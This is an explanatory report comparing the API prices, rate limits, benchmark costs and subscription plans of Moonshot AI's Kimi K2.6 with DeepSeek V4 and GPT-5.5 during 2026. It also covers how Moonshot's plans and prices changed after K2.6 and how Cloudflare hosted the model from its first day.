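API customers pay in advance. The minimum top-up is $1, and an account that has paid in $5 receives a $5 voucher. The total paid in also determines how fast the account can use the API. The July 2026 version of Moonshot AI's *Recharge and Rate Limiting* set these limits:

| Total paid in | Requests at once | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
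| $1 | 1 | 3 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| $10 | 50 | 200 | 2,000,000 | Unlimited |
| $20 | 100 | 500 | 3,000,000 | Unlimited |
| $100 | 200 | 5,000 | 3,000,000 | Unlimited |
| $1,000 | 400 | 5,000 | 4,000,000 | Unlimited |
| $3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | Unlimited |

One dollar would pay for the 50-turn session, but an account on the lowest tier couldn't finish it in a day. According to Moonshot AI's *Rate limits*, each request counts as the tokens sent plus the maximum reply length the developer has set, even if the actual reply is shorter. With a maximum of 16,000 tokens, the session would reach the daily limit after 25 turns and finish on the third day. Depositing $10 removes the daily limit.

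Vouchers don't count toward the tiers, so an account that has paid in $5 has $10 to spend with its voucher but still has the lowest limits. The voucher also may not cover every model. The limits apply to the user, not to each key, so creating more keys doesn't raise them. Moonshot AI still warned in November that it may change the limits temporarily when its servers are full.

Moonshot AI says it doesn't charge for requests it rejects because of a limit or overloaded servers. But OpenAI's software library, which also works with Moonshot's API, retries a failed request twice by default, so one failure can use up all three requests allowed per minute on the $1 tier. Timeouts can cost more, because Moonshot's server may still finish the reply and record the usage after the developer's program stops waiting.

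### Prices up to December 2026

K2.6's price didn't change in its first six months. On 26 October 2026, Moonshot AI still listed $0.95, $0.16 and $4.00. Its newer models cost more for the same 50-turn session:

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | 50-turn session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | $0.10 | $0.60 | $3.00 | $0.48 |
| K2.6 | $0.16 | $0.95 | $4.00 | $0.75 |
| K2.7 Code | $0.19 | $0.95 | $4.00 | $0.85 |
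| K2.7 Code, high-speed | $0.38 | $1.90 | $8.00 | $1.69 |
| K3 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $1.73 |

K2.7 Code has the same prices as K2.6 for new input and output, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code Pricing Explained* (2026) lists a higher price for cached input, which adds 13% to the cost of the session. The difference in practice is probably larger, because K2.7 Code always reasons and keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation.

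K3 brought a much bigger increase. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026) lists $3.00 for new input and $15.00 for output, and The Decoder took the price as a sign that very cheap Chinese AI was ending. The increase is smaller for agents. K3's output costs 3.75 times as much as K2.6's, but the session costs only 2.3 times as much because the price of cached input less than doubled. This assumes that both models write the same amount, but K3 always reasons, at maximum effort by default.

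Moonshot now also lists writing text to the cache as a separate item on bills for K3 models. For K3, storing text for five minutes costs $3.00 per million tokens, the same as new input, so the formula still works with K3's rates. Storing it for an hour costs $6.00. Moonshot calculates that the one-hour option pays for itself if the agent reuses the text at least twice within the hour, after the five-minute cache would have expired.

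K3.1 Pro is newer than K3 but cheaper, at $2.00 for input and $10.00 for output, according to Willison. If its cached input gets the same 90% discount as K3's, the 50-turn session costs about $1.15.

In early December 2026, Moonshot AI was still selling K2.6 to existing customers, but it planned to retire the K2 series, including K2.7 Code, within weeks. Moonshot AI says that when it retired K2.5, requests for that model began to return a "model not found" error, so programs that still call K2.6 in January will probably fail.

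Customers who stay with Moonshot will have to move to the K3 series, where even K3.1 Pro's rates for new input and output are more than twice K2.6's. Moonshot charges 60% of the standard price for K3 and K3.1 Pro batch jobs, which don't need an immediate reply. K3.1 Pro would then cost $1.20 for new input and $6.00 for output, still more than K2.6. Batch processing also doesn't suit an agent that needs each reply before it can send the next request.

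## Was Kimi K2.6 cheaper for the same work than DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5?

K2.6's closest rivals went on sale four days after it did, on 24 April 2026. DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, V4 Pro and V4 Flash, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.5 to API customers. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), in *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models*, listed V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and V4 Flash at 284 billion, both under the standard MIT licence. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.5's weights.

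GPT-5.5 at full effort cost from about 3.5 to more than 8 times as much as K2.6, depending on the measure. K2.6 was cheaper than V4 Pro only briefly, until DeepSeek cut V4 Pro's price by 75%. V4 Flash was always far cheaper than K2.6, but in April it was clearly weaker.

### Three measures of cost

The simplest measure is the list price, which anyone can check. It consists of the seller's rates per million tokens for new input, cached input and output. At launch, V4 Pro cost 83% more than K2.6 for new input, but 13% less for output and 9% less for cached input, so which model was cheaper depended on how much of each a job used.

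A blended price combines the rates into one number by assuming a mix of tokens. A common mix is three parts input to one part output, which for K2.6 gives:

(3 × $0.95 + 1 × $4.00) ÷ 4 = $1.71

This mix ignores the cache, so it suits a chatbot better than an agent. On its page for K2.6, Artificial Analysis uses seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output:

(7 × $0.16 + 2 × $0.95 + 1 × $4.00) ÷ 10 = $0.70

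Neither blend accounts for how many tokens a model uses. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering may cost more per answer than one that reasons for 5,000, even at a lower price per token.

The third measure, the cost to complete a benchmark, does count them. A tester gives every model the same tasks, then multiplies the tokens each one used by its prices. This comes closest to the cost of the same work, but the tasks may not resemble the customer's own. It also leaves out the time people spend checking results and repairing failures. The measured cost depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, so one model can have several.

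### What the tokens cost

The last column of this table shows what the 50-turn coding session that cost $0.75 on K2.6 would cost at each seller's rates, if every model used the same number of tokens and the cache always worked.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | Blend 3:1 | Blend 7:2:1 | 50-turn session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.6 | $0.16 | $0.95 | $4.00 | $1.71 | $0.70 | $0.75 |
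| V4 Pro at launch | $0.145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $2.18 | $0.80 | $0.78 |
| V4 Pro after the cuts | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.54 | $0.18 | $0.09 |
| V4 Flash after the cache cut | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.18 | $0.06 | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $11.25 | $4.35 | $3.01 |

Willison copied V4 Pro's launch rates of $1.74 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's price page, and DeepSeek later listed the reduced rates on its API page. The $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). The $0.50 for cached input is an inference from the blended price of $4.35 that Artificial Analysis lists for GPT-5.5 Instant, a variant of the model. The 7:2:1 formula gives exactly that price if cached input costs $0.50 and the other rates are the same as GPT-5.5's.

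At launch, K2.6 was 21% cheaper than V4 Pro on the 3:1 blend, 12% cheaper on the 7:2:1 blend and 4% cheaper for the coding session. After DeepSeek's price cuts, K2.6 costs about three times as much as V4 Pro on the 3:1 blend, four times as much on the 7:2:1 blend and nearly nine times as much for the session. The change is biggest for the session because it consists mostly of cached input, which DeepSeek made almost free.

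GPT-5.5, by contrast, costs 6.6 times as much as K2.6 on the 3:1 blend but only four times as much for the session. This is because OpenAI's premium is largest on output, which is only a small part of the session.

### How DeepSeek cut its price

Published figures for V4 Pro disagree because DeepSeek made two price cuts. On 26 April, two days after the launch, it cut the price of cached input by 90% for all its models, according to a passage from its documentation in CodeGrit's *A discount that stayed*. It also began a temporary 75% discount on V4 Pro, which Circlo reported would run until 5 May. Both cuts applied to V4 Pro's cached input, so its price fell from $0.145 to $0.003625, a fortieth of the launch price.

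DeepSeek later extended the discount to the end of May and then made it permanent. Zhang's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* dates the second announcement to Friday 22 May, while Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) dates it to Saturday. Customers were already paying the lower price, so their bills did not change. DeepSeek did not tell Reuters whether a better supply of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips was the reason for the decision.

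Karo Zieminski (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, checked DeepSeek's documentation on 5 August and found some price trackers still quoting $1.74 and $3.48, four times the real prices. A reader who relied on one of them would have concluded that K2.6 was the cheaper model months after that had stopped being true.

### What the April benchmark cost

Artificial Analysis ran all these models through its Intelligence Index, which in April combined ten tests, including graduate-level science questions, programming, customer service and office work. The scores and costs below come from its posts that month, except for V4 Pro's cost after the cut.

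| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost to run the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 60 | About $3,400 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 57 | About $1,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | About $900 |
| K2.6, reasoning | 54 | $948 |
| V4 Pro, max, at launch price | 52 | $1,071 |
| V4 Pro, max, after the cut | 52 | $268 |
| V4 Flash, max | 47 | $113 |

The $3,400 for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting is calculated from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), which put it 30% below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which cost $4,811. Chow's *DeepSeek V4 Pro tops global bang-for-buck ranking after 75% price cut* reported in May that GPT-5.5 cost about 12 times V4 Pro's new $268, which gives a similar figure of roughly $3,200.

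K2.6 used about 160 million reasoning tokens on the index, according to Artificial Analysis. At $4 per million, they cost $640, or two-thirds of its bill. V4 Pro generated 190 million output tokens, which cost $661 at the launch price. DeepSeek charged less per output token, but V4 Pro's extra tokens offset the lower price. This comparison is a little unfair to V4 Pro, because its count includes the answers, while K2.6's covers only the reasoning. V4 Flash generated even more output tokens, 240 million, but at $0.28 per million they cost only $67.

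GPT-5.5 needed far fewer tokens than K2.6. Artificial Analysis measured about 110 million reasoning tokens for GPT-5.4, the previous model, and found that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens. That suggests about 66 million for GPT-5.5, well under half of K2.6's count. Each GPT-5.5 token cost 7.5 times as much as a K2.6 token, but the whole run cost only about 3.5 times as much, so comparing list prices alone would overstate K2.6's advantage by about a factor of two.

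The cost figures may still overstate what K2.6 and GPT-5.5 cost to run as agents, because they seem to leave out the cache discount. V4 Pro's new figure of $268 is almost exactly a quarter of the original $1,071. Its price for cached input fell to a fortieth, so the total would have fallen further if cached input had been a noticeable part of the original bill.

K2.6's two-point lead over V4 Pro is also small. V4 Pro scored slightly higher on five of the ten tests, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, while K2.6 led the open-weights models on science questions, expert-level exam questions and scientific programming. On GDPval-AA, the office-work test, V4 Pro was rated 1554 and K2.6 1484. Someone choosing a model to prepare slides and spreadsheets could reasonably have preferred V4 Pro even at its launch price.

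### Who was on the Pareto frontier

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no rival is both cheaper and better. A buyer can ignore every model off the frontier, because some rival beats it on both price and quality. Choosing among the models on the frontier is harder, because a better score there always costs more.

Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) placed K2.6 on the frontier for score against price on 30 April, with V4 Pro just below it. K2.6 had a higher score and a lower launch price, scoring 54 at a blended $1.71 compared with V4 Pro's 52 at $2.18. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, which also scored 54, was on the frontier too.

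DeepSeek's price cut then put V4 Pro on the frontier, as Chow reported in May. The cut alone didn't push K2.6 off, because K2.6 still scored two points higher. But K2.6 had been 21% cheaper than V4 Pro in April, and after the cut it cost three times as much per token as V4 Pro.

K2.6's place on the frontier also depended on measuring cost by price per token. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview charged $2 for input and $12 for output, a 3:1 blend of $4.50, which was higher than K2.6's. But it completed the index for about $900, slightly less than K2.6, and scored 57, three points higher. Measured by the cost of the run, K2.6 was therefore not on the frontier. The $900 is a rounded figure, so the two runs may have cost the same, but K2.6 would still have the lower score.

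### Tests that priced real coding work

Few testers have priced all four models on the same programming job. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026) comes closest. It gave each model the same instructions to build a small chat application, with tests and packaging, and the programmer who ran the benchmark then read the code. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Score | Cost of the run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
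| K2.6 | 87 | About $1.19 | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 85 | About $10 | 18 minutes |
| V4 Flash | 78 | About $0.01 | 3 minutes |
| V4 Pro | 69 | About $0.05 | 22 minutes, did not finish |

This is K2.6's best result against GPT-5.5, with about the same quality at an eighth of the cost. The ranking covered 40 models, and none of those with a listed price per run was both cheaper and better than K2.6. The author recommended K2.6 for large volumes of automated work that a person reviews afterwards.

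Each model had only one run, though, so luck plays a large part in the scores. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 86 with one set of tools and 68 when the author ran it again through Moonshot's coding assistant, possibly on a slightly different version of the model. If a change of tools can move a score by 18 points, the two-point gap between K2.6 and GPT-5.5 is no evidence that either is better, and the nine-point gap between K2.6 and V4 Flash is only weak evidence. Luck is a less likely explanation for V4 Flash's price of one cent.

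Kilo's *We Tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash Against Claude Opus 4.7* ranked V4 Pro above K2.6, the reverse of the first test. Kilo, which sells a coding tool, gave four models the specification for a program called FlowGraph. V4 Pro scored 77 for $2.25, K2.6 scored 68 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91. V4 Flash scored 60 for two cents, but its program did not build and lacked some important parts. V4 Pro failed to finish the first test but beat K2.6 in this one, so together the tests give no reason to think that either model is the better programmer.

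A larger test supports part of the case that K2.6 was cheaper than GPT-5.5 for the same work. In May, Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 65 on an index of coding agents and cost $4.82 per task. Cursor's Composer 2.5, which started from Kimi weights, scored 62 at $0.07 per task, less than a sixtieth of the cost. Cursor did its own training on the model, so the result doesn't carry over to K2.6.

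### When GPT-5.5 was worth the extra money

GPT-5.5's advantage is mostly in difficult work. Artificial Analysis compared it with K2.6, V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro, the three leading open-weights models of April. On TerminalBench Hard, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, GPT-5.5 succeeded 61% of the time and the open models 43% to 46%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, GPT-5.5 scored 44% and the open models 34% to 36%. The widest relative gap was on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, where GPT-5.5 scored 27% and the open models 4% to 12%.

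GPT-5.5 also led GDPval-AA with a rating of 1785, about 300 points above K2.6. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means a judge would prefer GPT-5.5's work about 85% of the time.

OpenAI argues that GPT-5.5 often gets better results with "fewer tokens and fewer retries". The token count supports the claim about tokens. For the claim about retries, OpenAI relies mainly on its own tests and on early users, several of whom work for its customers. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), who are independent of OpenAI, tried the model and reached a similar but narrower view. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, they judged it "materially better at some tasks" than all other models.

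On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests more ordinary programming, OpenAI reports 58.6% for GPT-5.5, the same score Moonshot reported for K2.6. Each company tested its own model, so the scores are not precisely comparable, but they give a buyer little reason to pay several times as much for GPT-5.5 to fix routine bugs.

GPT-5.5 is less reliable than K2.6 in one respect. When it did not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 39% for K2.6 and 94% for V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 answered more factual questions correctly than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested, but a user who can't check the answers may care more about the errors.

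Whether a higher success rate pays for itself depends largely on what a failure costs. Suppose a person checks every attempt and has the model start again if it failed. If an attempt costs *a* in tokens and *h* in the person's time, and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a finished task is:

(a + h) ÷ p

The AkitaOnRails prices are $1.19 per attempt for K2.6 and $10 for GPT-5.5. Assuming success rates of 45% and 61%, in line with TerminalBench Hard, a finished task costs $2.64 with K2.6 and $16.39 with GPT-5.5 if an automatic test checks the work for free. If checking each attempt takes $10 of someone's time, the costs rise to $24.87 and $32.79. GPT-5.5 becomes cheaper when a check costs more than about $24, which is about 14 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

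These inputs come from two unrelated tests, so the $24 is only a rough guide. The formula also favours K2.6 because it assumes every retry is an independent chance to succeed. A model that lacks the ability to solve a physics problem will probably keep failing it, however cheap the retries are.

The better argument for GPT-5.5 may be its medium setting, which scored 57 and cost about $1,200 to run through the index, 27% more than K2.6 for three more points. Most comparisons use GPT-5.5's most expensive setting, which cost about 3.5 times as much as K2.6. A buyer who wanted something a little better than K2.6 didn't have to pay that much, and could have chosen Gemini 3.1 Pro for no extra money.

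### How the ranking changed after April

DeepSeek released an improved V4 Flash, version 0731, at the end of July. It kept the old price and scored 50 on the Intelligence Index of the time, ten points more than the April version, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. By then Artificial Analysis was reporting the average cost per task in the index instead of the cost of the whole run. The new V4 Flash cost about $0.028 per task.

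K2.6 cost about 28 cents per task, roughly ten times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash. That estimate comes from a description of the chart in Willison (2026), *9 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"*, which places K2.6 among the models of similar or lower intelligence. If K2.6 scored no higher than V4 Flash, it had lost its place on the frontier, this time to a model that was at least as good at a tenth of the price. Even the April version of V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*.

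The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reported the same three cents, along with 86 cents for Kimi K3 and $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrongly described these per-task costs as the cost of the full benchmark suite. Running the full suite on the April version of V4 Flash had cost $113.

The newer measure also accounts for the cache more realistically. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the company combines token counts from each model's API with live measurements of that model's cache hit rate. It bases costs on token prices and ignores subscriptions. A cost per task from August or later therefore can't simply be converted into one of April's totals.

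#### Why the scores fell

Models from April score much lower on later versions of the index because the tests changed. V4 Pro fell from 52 to 44, V4 Flash from 47 to 40, and GPT-5.5 at its highest setting from 60 to 38 on the version that Artificial Analysis now shows. K2.6's later scores are lower for the same reason, as its released weights did not change.

By August the index had nine tests instead of ten. Artificial Analysis had dropped an instruction-following test, replaced a telephone company customer-service test with one for a bank, and moved to newer versions of the terminal and office-work tests. Version 5, announced on 27 October, added two benchmarks, upgraded three and drew most of its questions from private data. Harder tests leave more room for new models to improve but make old scores look worse. K2.6's score of 54 from April can be compared with V4 Pro's 52 from the same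 month, but not with the 50 for July's V4 Flash.

#### DeepSeek raises its prices

The "permanent" discount lasted less than four months. By September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed higher rates for both V4 models, with rates doubled at peak hours (9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, Monday to Friday). V4 Pro cost $0.66 for new input and $1.98 for output off-peak. At peak hours, it cost $1.32 for new input and $3.96 for output. The peak rate for output was higher than the launch price.

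This partly reversed the order again:

| | Blend 3:1 | Blend 7:2:1 | 50-turn session |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.6 | $1.71 | $0.70 | $0.75 |
| V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.99 | $0.35 | $0.20 |
| V4 Pro, peak | $1.98 | $0.69 | $0.40 |

At peak hours, K2.6 was again cheaper than V4 Pro for work with little cached input. The two cost the same on the 7:2:1 blend, and V4 Pro was still cheaper for a long coding session. Peak hours cover only about a fifth of the week, and a European or American company can avoid many of them.

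V4 Pro had also improved. Willison's August notes imply that the version DeepSeek was selling by September scored 53, compared with 45 for the April version on nearly the same index. Customers who paid the peak price were therefore getting a better model than the April version, which K2.6 had narrowly beaten.

V4 Flash remained cheaper than K2.6 at all hours. None of its off-peak rates rose to more than 2.5 times the earlier rate, so a task that had cost 2.8 cents would cost at most 7 cents off-peak and 14 cents at peak, compared with 28 cents on K2.6.

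By October, comparisons covered the successors to these models. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested agents on an archive of scanned financial records and found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash cost $0.25 per attempt and Kimi K3 cost $2.55. V4.1 Flash cost less because its price per token was much lower, even though it wrote about six times as many tokens as K3 and reread nearly three times as much cached text.

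## What did a Kimi Code subscription cost and include?

Kimi Code is Moonshot's coding agent. A programmer describes a job, and the agent reads the project's code, edits files and runs commands. It works in the terminal (the text window where programmers type commands) or in a code editor.

Kimi Code came with the Kimi membership, which also covers the agents on the Kimi website. API credit doesn't pay for it.

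### The plans and their prices

The cheapest paid plan outside China, Moderato, cost $19 a month, or $15 a month when paid annually. Moonshot's help page Kimi *Pricing details* lists both prices, while Moonshot AI's pricing article of 22 April 2026 gives only the $15 rate. The often-quoted $20 is a rounding of $19. A customer on Moonshot's forum similarly described the $39 plan as a $40 subscription.

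| Plan | Monthly | Paid yearly | Kimi Code quota | Agent tasks a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adagio | Free | Free | None | About 6 |
| Moderato | $19 | $180 | 1× | About 60 |
| Allegretto | $39 | $372 | 5× | About 150 |
| Allegro | $99 | $948 | 15× | About 360 |
| Vivace | $199 | $1,908 | 30× | About 720 |

The last column is Moonshot's estimate for a member who uses every credit on ordinary agent tasks. The free plan allowed one such task at a time and 200 requests for professional data, but it didn't include Agent Swarm or Kimi Code.

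The price per unit of Kimi Code quota fell most between Moderato and Allegretto, which gave five times the quota for about twice the price. The amount of quota included in Moderato cost $19 on that plan, $7.80 on Allegretto and about $6.60 on the two highest plans.

Moonshot set separate prices in China. *K2.6 membership*, a page on a site that compares AI plans, lists Andante at ¥49 a month, Moderato at ¥99, Allegretto at ¥199 and Allegro at ¥699. At seven yuan to the dollar, Moderato cost about $14 in China and Allegro about $100, so Chinese customers paid less for the smaller plans but not for Allegro.

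The same site reports Kimi Code quotas of 1×, 4×, 20× and 60× for the Chinese plans. These multipliers are higher than the international ones, probably because the unit is smaller. Moderato, Allegretto and Allegro have the same 1:5:15 ratio in both lists, which suggests that the Chinese unit is Andante's quota and that this was a quarter of Moderato's.

### How Moonshot metered use

Moonshot at first counted requests, so a one-line question used as much of the quota as a request containing a whole codebase. In *Error code*, a thread on Moonshot's forum, a customer complained that a limit of 500 requests had turned into a percentage overnight. Moonshot replied that it had switched to counting tokens, and that customers would get more use for their money when their requests hit the cache.

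The membership as a whole changed in a similar way. Moonshot replaced the separate allowances for each feature, such as 20 presentations, with a single pool of credits, which it deducts according to the tokens a task uses. In Kimi's notice about the change, Moonshot estimated that a member who made only presentations could now make 40 to 50.

A Kimi Code subscriber in the K2.6 period could run into any of these limits:

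- **Five hours.** The plan allowed a certain amount of use in any five-hour stretch. Kimi's membership guide puts it at roughly 300 to 1,200 requests, depending on the plan, with up to 30 running at once.
- **Seven days.** A second quota refreshed every seven days from the start of the subscription, and unused credits expired.
- **One month.** The shared pool refreshed with each monthly billing cycle, even for customers who had paid for a year.

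Moonshot's help pages disagreed about whether Kimi Code used the membership's shared credits or had a separate pool. A later page, *Membership Credit Updates and Usage Rules*, reconciles the two accounts. Kimi Code has its own five-hour and weekly limits on the older plans, but its use also counts against the shared monthly pool. This was probably already the case under K2.6, because Moonshot's reply in *Kimi code 2.6 major bug, horrendous support, epic engine!* mentions the customer's complaint about "weekly vs. monthly allocation".

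The monthly pool could be a tighter limit on the more expensive plans. Allegretto's Kimi Code quota was five times Moderato's, but its estimated number of agent tasks, which reflects the size of the pool, was only two and a half times Moderato's. If four weeks of Kimi Code at full quota could use up Moderato's pool, two weeks could use up Allegretto's.

Other features also use a member's monthly credits, sometimes when the member is doing nothing. Kimi Claw, a personal assistant that runs on Moonshot's servers, uses about 0.6% of them each day, according to Kimi's *Membership Pricing and Plan Overview*, which describes the Chinese plans. That adds up to about 18% over 30 days.

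In the thread *On $99 plan but ran out of quota in 3 days*, a customer who had renewed on 28 February reported having no quota left by 3 March. Moonshot replied that the $99 plan should last most individuals and suggested checking whether someone had stolen the customer's key. This is a single report about K2.5, and the thread doesn't show what used up the quota.

### Which tools worked with the plan

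Subscribers could use Kimi models in programs other than Moonshot's own. They could create a key and enter it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, or in Roo Code, an extension for the editor VS Code. The program then sent its requests to Moonshot's servers, and a Kimi model answered them.

Moonshot listed only those two tools and its own Kimi Code CLI as supported, and warned that using the key elsewhere might count as misuse and lead to restricted access. The membership guide was less strict and mentioned "other mainstream coding agents". In its current documentation, Moonshot also covers other tools but threatens to suspend members who disguise which program is sending the requests.

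The plan was for personal development only, and Moonshot directed companies to the API. An earlier version of the rules, Kimi's *Benefit Description*, also prohibited using the key in unapproved automated products. A freelance programmer could therefore write an app with Kimi Code but could not use the subscription to generate the finished app's responses to its users.

### When $19 was cheaper than paying by the token

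On the API, $19 would cover about 25 of the 50-turn coding sessions that cost about $0.75 each. Together, those sessions use around 87 million tokens, 96% of them cached input. The same $19 would buy 4.75 million output tokens at $4 per million, but that comparison is less useful because an agent mostly rereads its input.

Moderato was therefore cheaper for someone who ran more than 25 such sessions a month, or slightly more than one per working day, if the quota allowed that many. With annual billing, the break-even point was about 20 sessions. Heavier work also lowered it. With an extra 2,000 reasoning tokens on each turn, a session cost $1.61 on the API, so $19 paid for only about 12.

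The more expensive plans required much more use to become cheaper than the API. Allegretto broke even at about 52 sessions, Allegro at 133 and Vivace at 267. A programmer would buy one of these because Moderato's quota was too small, and would save money only by using enough of the larger quota.

A Moderato subscriber could probably break even within the five-hour limit. If Moderato, the cheapest plan, had the lowest limit in Moonshot's range, 300 requests, it allowed six 50-turn sessions every five hours, so 25 sessions would fit into five such periods. Breaking even took six or seven sessions a week, but it is harder to judge whether the weekly quota allowed that many because Moonshot doesn't say how many tokens it contains.

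Nobody can calculate from the published figures how much API use a full Moderato quota was worth. Moonshot shows the balance only as a percentage, and its request counts are approximate because it meters tokens. Different models and settings also use credits at different rates. According to Kimi's current overview, for example, K3 with a million-token context window uses about twice as much quota as the 256K version.

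A subscriber can still measure how much usage the weekly quota covers. Suppose the coding tool records a typical session's tokens, which would cost about $0.74 at K2.6's API prices, and the Kimi Code console shows that the session used 2% of the quota. The full quota would then cover 50 such sessions, worth about $37. That result would hold only for the model and plan tested, and only until Moonshot changed the quotas.

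Moonshot's advice to members suggests that its plans give more use per dollar than the API. It now sells Extra Usage, a prepaid balance for members who have used up their quota, at rates close to the API's. According to Kimi's *Membership Benefits*, heavy users will usually save money by moving to a higher plan instead. This is a seller's claim, and it comes without figures.

The API was the better choice for occasional use. Someone who ran five sessions a month would pay less than $4 through the API, while a subscriber who took a week off lost that week's quota.

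### Moonshot stops taking new subscribers

Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions on the evening of 19 July 2026, within days of launching K3. According to the company's statement, reproduced in 杨 (2026), *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*, requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and nearly filled its servers. Moonshot said it would reserve its existing capacity for current subscribers and reopen sales gradually as it added machines. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) also reported that existing members would keep their benefits.

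Would-be subscribers could not get K3 from an outside host before Moonshot released its weights on 27 July. K2.6's weights had been public for three months by then. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), argued that open weights let a company with too few chips use other companies' machines.

The statement also said future customers would buy Kimi and Kimi Code separately. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* described the plan as one membership for the website, app and office features and another for programming. Customers were confused, and the next day Moonshot apologised in Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026). Moonshot said the old plans would keep renewing, and that it was still revising the new ones and had no launch date.

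The plans that Moonshot eventually sold did not follow the announced split. Kimi's *Membership plans overview*, with prices captured on 19 October, lists four international plans that all include Kimi Code and share one pool of credits:

| Old name | New name | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| Moderato | Plus | $19 |
| Allegretto | Pro | $39 |
| Allegro | Max | $99 |
| Vivace | Ultra | $199 |

Some time after 29 July, when it was still using the old plan names, Moonshot AI removed the weekly limit for new customers but kept the five-hour limit and the monthly pool. A programmer on a new plan can therefore use most of the monthly pool in one busy week. Existing subscribers keep their old plans, including the weekly limit, unless they choose to switch. A pricing article that Moonshot AI updated on 16 November still advertises "weekly refreshed usage quotas" for the new plans, but the membership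 documentation is more specific and compares the old and new rules directly.

In China, the cheapest plan with Kimi Code has doubled in price for new customers, from ¥49 to ¥99, although Moonshot described the prices as unchanged. The old ¥49 plan included Kimi Code, but the new one, Go, doesn't, so new customers have to buy Plus at ¥99.

The larger international plans may also offer less of a discount than before. Moonshot now advertises Pro, Max and Ultra as having 2, 5 and 10 times the agent credits, apparently compared with Plus, for about the same multiples of the price. Its plan tables no longer list the old Kimi Code multipliers of 5, 15 and 30, so a programmer can't tell whether Pro is as good a bargain as Allegretto was.

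### The models after K2.6

K2.6 was the main Kimi Code model for only about two months. *K2.6 membership* reports that K2.7 Code came out in June and replaced it for programming, while K2.6 remained in the chat service. Someone who paid $180 in April for a year of Moderato was therefore buying access to a series of models, starting with K2.6.

K2.8 Preview replaced K2.7 Code as the standard model in September. Members on the $19 plan can now also choose K3 or K3.1 Pro, but only those paying $39 or more get the high-speed versions and the million-token context window for these models. At K3's API prices, the 50-turn session costs $1.73, so $19 would pay for about 11 of them. Moonshot doesn't disclose how many sessions the quota covers, but if the number is the same for both models, a subscription is a better deal for K3 than it was for K2.6.

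In October, subscribers using the new K3.1 Pro ran into rate limits and found that it used up their credits unnecessarily fast. Moonshot apologised on 26 October and restored 25% of every current member's monthly quota, about a week's use, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi就K3.1 Pro限流致歉* (2026). Moonshot also said it was reducing unnecessary calls to subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) and shortening the model's output, so that subscribers could get more done with the same quota.

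## Who hosted the model on its first day, and how?

All requests from Kimi Code subscribers go to Moonshot's servers. From 20 April 2026, developers could also buy access to K2.6 by the token from third-party hosts. Cloudflare's hosting is the best documented, because its engineers had already described in detail how they served K2.5.

### What Cloudflare offered

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of data centres that many websites use to load faster and protect against attacks. Its Workers AI service runs AI models in those data centres on GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Customers share the GPUs and pay by the token, so they don't have to rent or manage any machines.

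On 20 April, Cloudflare announced K2.6 "in partnership with Moonshot AI for Day 0 support", meaning support from the day of release. Cloudflare didn't explain what the partnership involved, and the licence didn't require one.

Developers could call the model in three ways. Programs running on Cloudflare's platform could use a built-in connection. Those running elsewhere could send requests to Cloudflare's web interface, or to a second address that accepts OpenAI's request format. All three worked with AI Gateway, Cloudflare's tool for managing requests to many models in one place.

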